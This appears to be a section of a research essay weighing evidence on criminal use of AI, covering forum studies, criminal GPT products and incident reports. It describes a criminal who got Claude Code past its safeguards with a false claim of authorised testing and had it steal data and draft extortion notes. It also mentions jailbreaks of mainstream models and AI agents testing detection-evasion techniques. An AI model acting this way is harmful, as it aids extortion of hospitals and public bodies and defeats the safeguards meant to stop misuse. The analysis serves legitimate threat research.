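Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes "WormGPT" as a generic brand whose current versions share no code with the original, and says that FraudGPT now relies on wrappers too. It regards many smaller names, including Evil-GPT and XXXGPT, as short-lived rebrandings or scams, though it says some do offer uncensored answers. The headline of a December article on the Russian technology site CNews, *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), says that sellers are passing off ordinary AI models to novice attackers as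 hacking software. The article puts the usual subscription at $20 to $50.

Many criminals don't buy criminal GPTs. Rapid7 says free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services are often the default at the cheap end of the market. Sophos found one seller, "VOLTIC", advertising access to several AI models as a way to save money. Buyers of such access get the real model, which presumably still refuses some requests.

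Trend Micro, ThreatDown and Rapid7 all sell protection against the attacks they describe, and ThreatDown's July report tells readers they have six months to prepare. Their main finding is still credible because it makes the criminal products look less original than advertised, it agrees with what university researchers found in 2023, and Google confirmed it in Xanthorox's case.

ThreatDown counted 6,644 free models on the public website Hugging Face whose labels, such as "uncensored", suggested that someone had removed their refusals. People had downloaded them about 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown put this under the heading "Millions of malicious models", but the millions are downloads, and the figures don't show how many of the downloaders were criminals. The models give sellers of criminal GPTs serious competition. ThreatDown points out that a criminal could pay $50 a week for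 a tool called GhostGPT or run one of these models privately for free.

Luciferus, the "uncensored" subscription on Exploit that Markovic describes, may be a paid version of such a model. Its seller claimed a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Sophos could not verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the model was Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The price was $35 to $75 a month in the forum advert but about $22 to $47 on the product's own website. This time Sophos tried the product, asking the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer. It received the source code with an explanation in Russian, but the researchers did not run the code and so could not confirm that it worked.

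## What forum posts can show about AI-enabled cybercrime

Sophos' 2023 study found few posts by criminals about AI, but that doesn't establish that the threat was low. That conclusion depends on three inferences: that few posts meant little interest, that little interest meant few users, and that few users meant little harm. Sophos never made this argument and warned that the forum posts were not representative, but anyone who read only the press release could easily have reached that conclusion. Each inference can fail separately, and by late 2026 there was evidence on all three.

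### From few posts to little interest

A topic can make up a tiny share of a forum's posts and still be growing fast. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, an English-language forum on the anonymity network Tor, covering February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, contained any of the study's 32 AI-related search terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT". But these posts and comments averaged 29.1 a month after ChatGPT's release, about 20 times the earlier average of 1.4.

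The growth figure is slightly off because the researchers divided the later mentions by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Using 38 gives about 27 mentions a month, which is still nearly 19 times the earlier rate. The researchers also did not compare AI's share of all posts in the two periods, so some of the rise may come from Dread getting busier. The 0.30% figure probably understates recent interest, because more than half of the period came before ChatGPT existed and the published list of terms does not include "AI" by itself.

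Interest also varied widely between communities. The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions of AI, which came up in about 1% of its posts and comments. The communities for banks and money laundering produced eight mentions in total over eight years. Where people traded stolen card data, posts about AI were rare but attracted a median of eight comments, against four for other posts. In the hacking community, posts about AI attracted no more comments than usual, which Sundriyal and colleagues take as a sign that AI had become routine there.

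Sophos' 2023 count of forum posts covered a single period, so it could show that AI was a small topic but not whether it was growing.

Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums and chat channels, has published much larger figures. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026. Its *AI Threat Report* (2026) counts another 17.4 million in October alone, almost double the September figure. But 13.6 million of the October posts were Telegram adverts for AI services, and growth in those adverts accounts for about 85% of the increase from September.

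Flashpoint acknowledges that its figures do not count people, services or attacks, and that sellers repeat the same advert across many channels. The count can therefore rise without any more people becoming interested in AI. Flashpoint also changes its search queries over time. It does not publish the total number of posts it searched, so readers cannot calculate a percentage to compare with the 0.30% on Dread.

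The figures also vary too much to be a good measure of interest. Flashpoint counted 362,000 mentions in November 2025 and more than 6 million in December, and took this as a sign of "a rapid transition from experimentation" to real use. The average for the next six months was about 3.7 million. Spam or a change in the searches is a more likely explanation than criminals taking up AI within a month and then losing some interest.

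### From little interest to little adoption

Reading threads gives a better idea of adoption than counting them. The largest study of this kind is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), three researchers at British universities. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. With a keyword search, they found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

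The keyword count includes threads that are not about AI, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". When the researchers had a program group the threads by subject, only 11 of the 122 subjects concerned AI, and these never had more than 100 threads a month. However, the program failed to assign a subject to 44% of the threads in six boards known to be about AI.

The researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the different subjects. An LLM running on their own machines selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming with AI. The threads the LLM selected were longer and more detailed, but the researchers warn that reading only those would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, since most forum users were doing other things. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

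Hughes and colleagues found that LLMs gave novices little benefit. Unskilled users already had scripts written by other people, which were more useful to them than chatbot code they could not correct. Skilled users saved time, but mostly on ordinary programming for their jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using an LLM to discover a new software flaw or to make remote-control malware harder to detect.

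AI made more difference in schemes where each attempt earned very little. Users filled websites with generated text to collect advertising money, produced ebooks for sale, or used AI text and pictures in romance scams. Even these methods took a lot of manual work, because people had to edit the text and introduce automated posts slowly to avoid platform bans.

Talk of criminal GPTs declined from early 2024. Much of it had been requests for free access and speculation about the future, and hardly anyone reported success. Users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead, but from late 2024 they complained that a jailbreak usually worked for only a week or a few days. Some switched to free models they could run themselves, though these were slower and less capable. The researchers conclude that refusals make misuse difficult enough to hold back novices, but not motivated attackers. This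 finding is more credible because they openly criticize the AI industry and had no obvious wish to praise its safeguards.

Forum posts could mislead if capable criminals keep quiet about what works. Hughes and colleagues accept that some probably do, but argue that a working method would normally lead to a visible trade in tools, services and guides. Criminals have long made money by packaging difficult techniques for less skilled customers, and a seller who could show real results from AI would gain buyers and status. The researchers did find forum users sharing methods for spam websites, where AI was useful, so users did not keep quiet about everything that worked.

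This reply is persuasive for novices, who depend on what others sell or explain, but weaker for skilled criminals using ordinary commercial products. The researchers describe users asking for bots that could browse online marketplaces, and others telling them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. No criminal market developed because nobody needed one, since someone who can write malware with a commercial coding assistant has no reason to buy a criminal version. The forums might then show only a trade in accounts, which the researchers did find.

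Posts about a use of AI can decline even when people have adopted it successfully. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that users stopped asking because they had learned how to do it. Threads about criminal GPTs also declined, apparently because the products disappointed people. Only the content of the threads suggests that the two declines had different causes.

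Flashpoint claims more broadly that criminals now run AI on private systems and have less need of public forums. This may be true of some, since the free models are easy to obtain. But if rising and falling numbers of posts both count as signs of adoption, no number of posts could be evidence against adoption. Sundriyal and colleagues are more careful in explaining why AI hardly comes up in Dread's banking and laundering communities. They say their data cannot show whether AI is of limited use there, has yet to catch on, or is something people avoid discussing on a semi-public forum.

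### From little adoption to little harm

The last step is the weakest, because a few people can do a great deal of damage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

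The criminal gave Claude Code a file of instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also used the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay. It then wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin and threatening to publish the data.

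All this happened during the period that Hughes and colleagues studied. One such person might write a few forum posts, or none, and would not visibly change a count. Anthropic does not name the victims or say how many paid, and its sample documents are simulations, so outsiders cannot check how successful the attacks were. But Anthropic saw the requests, which a victim's own investigators normally never see.

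The intruder whom Sophos caught in May 2026 left a different kind of evidence. The dozen or so AI agents described earlier were running from an unauthorised device inside a customer's network. According to Sophos, the attacker had set up three virtual machines, one protected by Sophos' software, one by its competitor CrowdStrike's, and one left unprotected for comparison. The agents read published security research, picked out attack techniques, reproduced them on these machines and recorded the results. They tested more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection.

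This matters even if none of the techniques were new, because the attacker later used the results in real attacks. Sophos found no sign of AI inside the malware the attacker deployed. Without the device to examine, investigators might have seen an ordinary ransomware attack and never known that the attacker had used AI to prepare it. Sophos (2026) calls the case "one of the first provable demonstrations" of attackers using AI to drive their operations.

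Sophos therefore thinks that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. This is reasonable, but it also suits Sophos's commercial interests, and it doesn't show how much more common the attacks are. The report cites other serious cases, including an attacker who used commercial AI tools to compromise more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks. Another case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, involved Chinese state-sponsored spies who used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of a campaign against about 30 targets. Sophos calls this case anomalous and says that fully autonomous attacks remain unconfirmed at scale.

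The evidence for newer cases is often less clear. In October 2026, according to Flashpoint, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported that intruders had obtained password hashes and multifactor authentication secrets from a European government body within two hours. The intruders' commands produced output in a format that software could easily read, which suggested that an AI agent might have been involved, but the researchers did not establish this. The same month, a seller on Exploit advertised an AI agent called Nexus Code and claimed to have used it against real targets, but nobody has verified the claim.

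More modest gains may be widespread. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. An attacker who saves a few hours on each task may do more harm over a year without any of their attacks looking unusual.

Fraud is another area where forum discussion does not match the harm. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. On the forums Hughes and colleagues read, talk of using deepfakes for commercial fraud was largely speculation, and they thought the real activity was probably confined to more professional groups. The FBI's figures are also uncertain, since victims may not realise that a fraudster used AI, or may wrongly suspect it.

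Totals for cybercrime as a whole don't show how much AI has helped criminals either. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports Flashpoint's finding that verified ransomware victims rose 45% from a year earlier, to 6,256, in the first half of 2026. Total ransom payments, however, had fallen about 8% to $820 million, and only 28% of victims paid. AI may have helped attackers reach more victims, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of other changes.

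### Capability tests, forum studies and incident records

A model's capabilities are a separate question from how criminals use it, as Sophos' own publications from November 2023 illustrate. Sophos' *The Dark Side of AI* explains that the company's data scientists first tried to have LLMs create the whole fake online shop mentioned earlier from scratch. The models could produce the individual pieces, but fitting them together without a person's help was difficult.

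The team succeeded by customising a ready-made template instead. To make more shops, they used Auto-GPT, a program that divides a goal into tasks for several AI agents. One agent wrote the data about the shop and its products, while others produced pictures, a recording of the supposed owner's voice, the website code and advertisements.

This showed that a fraud campaign of this kind was technically possible in 2023, at least for a team of specialists, but not that criminals were running one. In the press release, Ben Gelman, a Sophos data scientist, called the system "more advanced than the tools criminals are currently using". Hughes and colleagues similarly say of academic experiments with jailbreaks that a method that works in a laboratory may cost a criminal more than an old script that already works. The purchase test by Lin and colleagues comes closer to criminal practice because it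 used products on sale, but it too measured what the tools could do, not how often anyone used them in a crime.

| Evidence | What it can answer | Data end | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos' scam shops | Whether specialists could automate a fraud with GPT-4 | 2023 | A security company |
| Sophos' first forum study | What users of four forums thought of AI | November 2023 | A security company |
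| Anthropic's extortion case | How one criminal used Claude | August 2025 | The company that makes Claude |
| Hughes and colleagues | What users of open forums reported doing with AI | 10 December 2025 | University researchers |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | How often and where AI came up on Dread | January 2026 | Academic researchers |
| Sophos' 12-agent case | How one attacker prepared malware with AI | The intrusion dates from May 2026, the report from July | A security company |
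| Flashpoint's post count | How many matching posts its searches found | October 2026 | A company that sells threat monitoring |

The companies have seen evidence that academics cannot, but they also have something to sell. Sophos ends its account of the scam shops by mentioning an AI security product it was developing, and Flashpoint follows its warning about hidden criminal AI with advice to buy the kind of intelligence it provides. Anthropic's report is embarrassing because a criminal got past Claude's safeguards, yet it also advertises the company's ability to catch such people. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the companies' claims about how common AI-enabled attacks are. They matter less where a company describes the particular files and machines it examined.

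Academic researchers publish more slowly than security companies. The CrimeBB and Dread studies both use data from before February 2026, so neither could measure any effect of the year's new models on the forums. Hughes and colleagues say that a major innovation in 2026 could change the situation. For the months since the two studies' data ends, the evidence from forums comes mainly from security companies.
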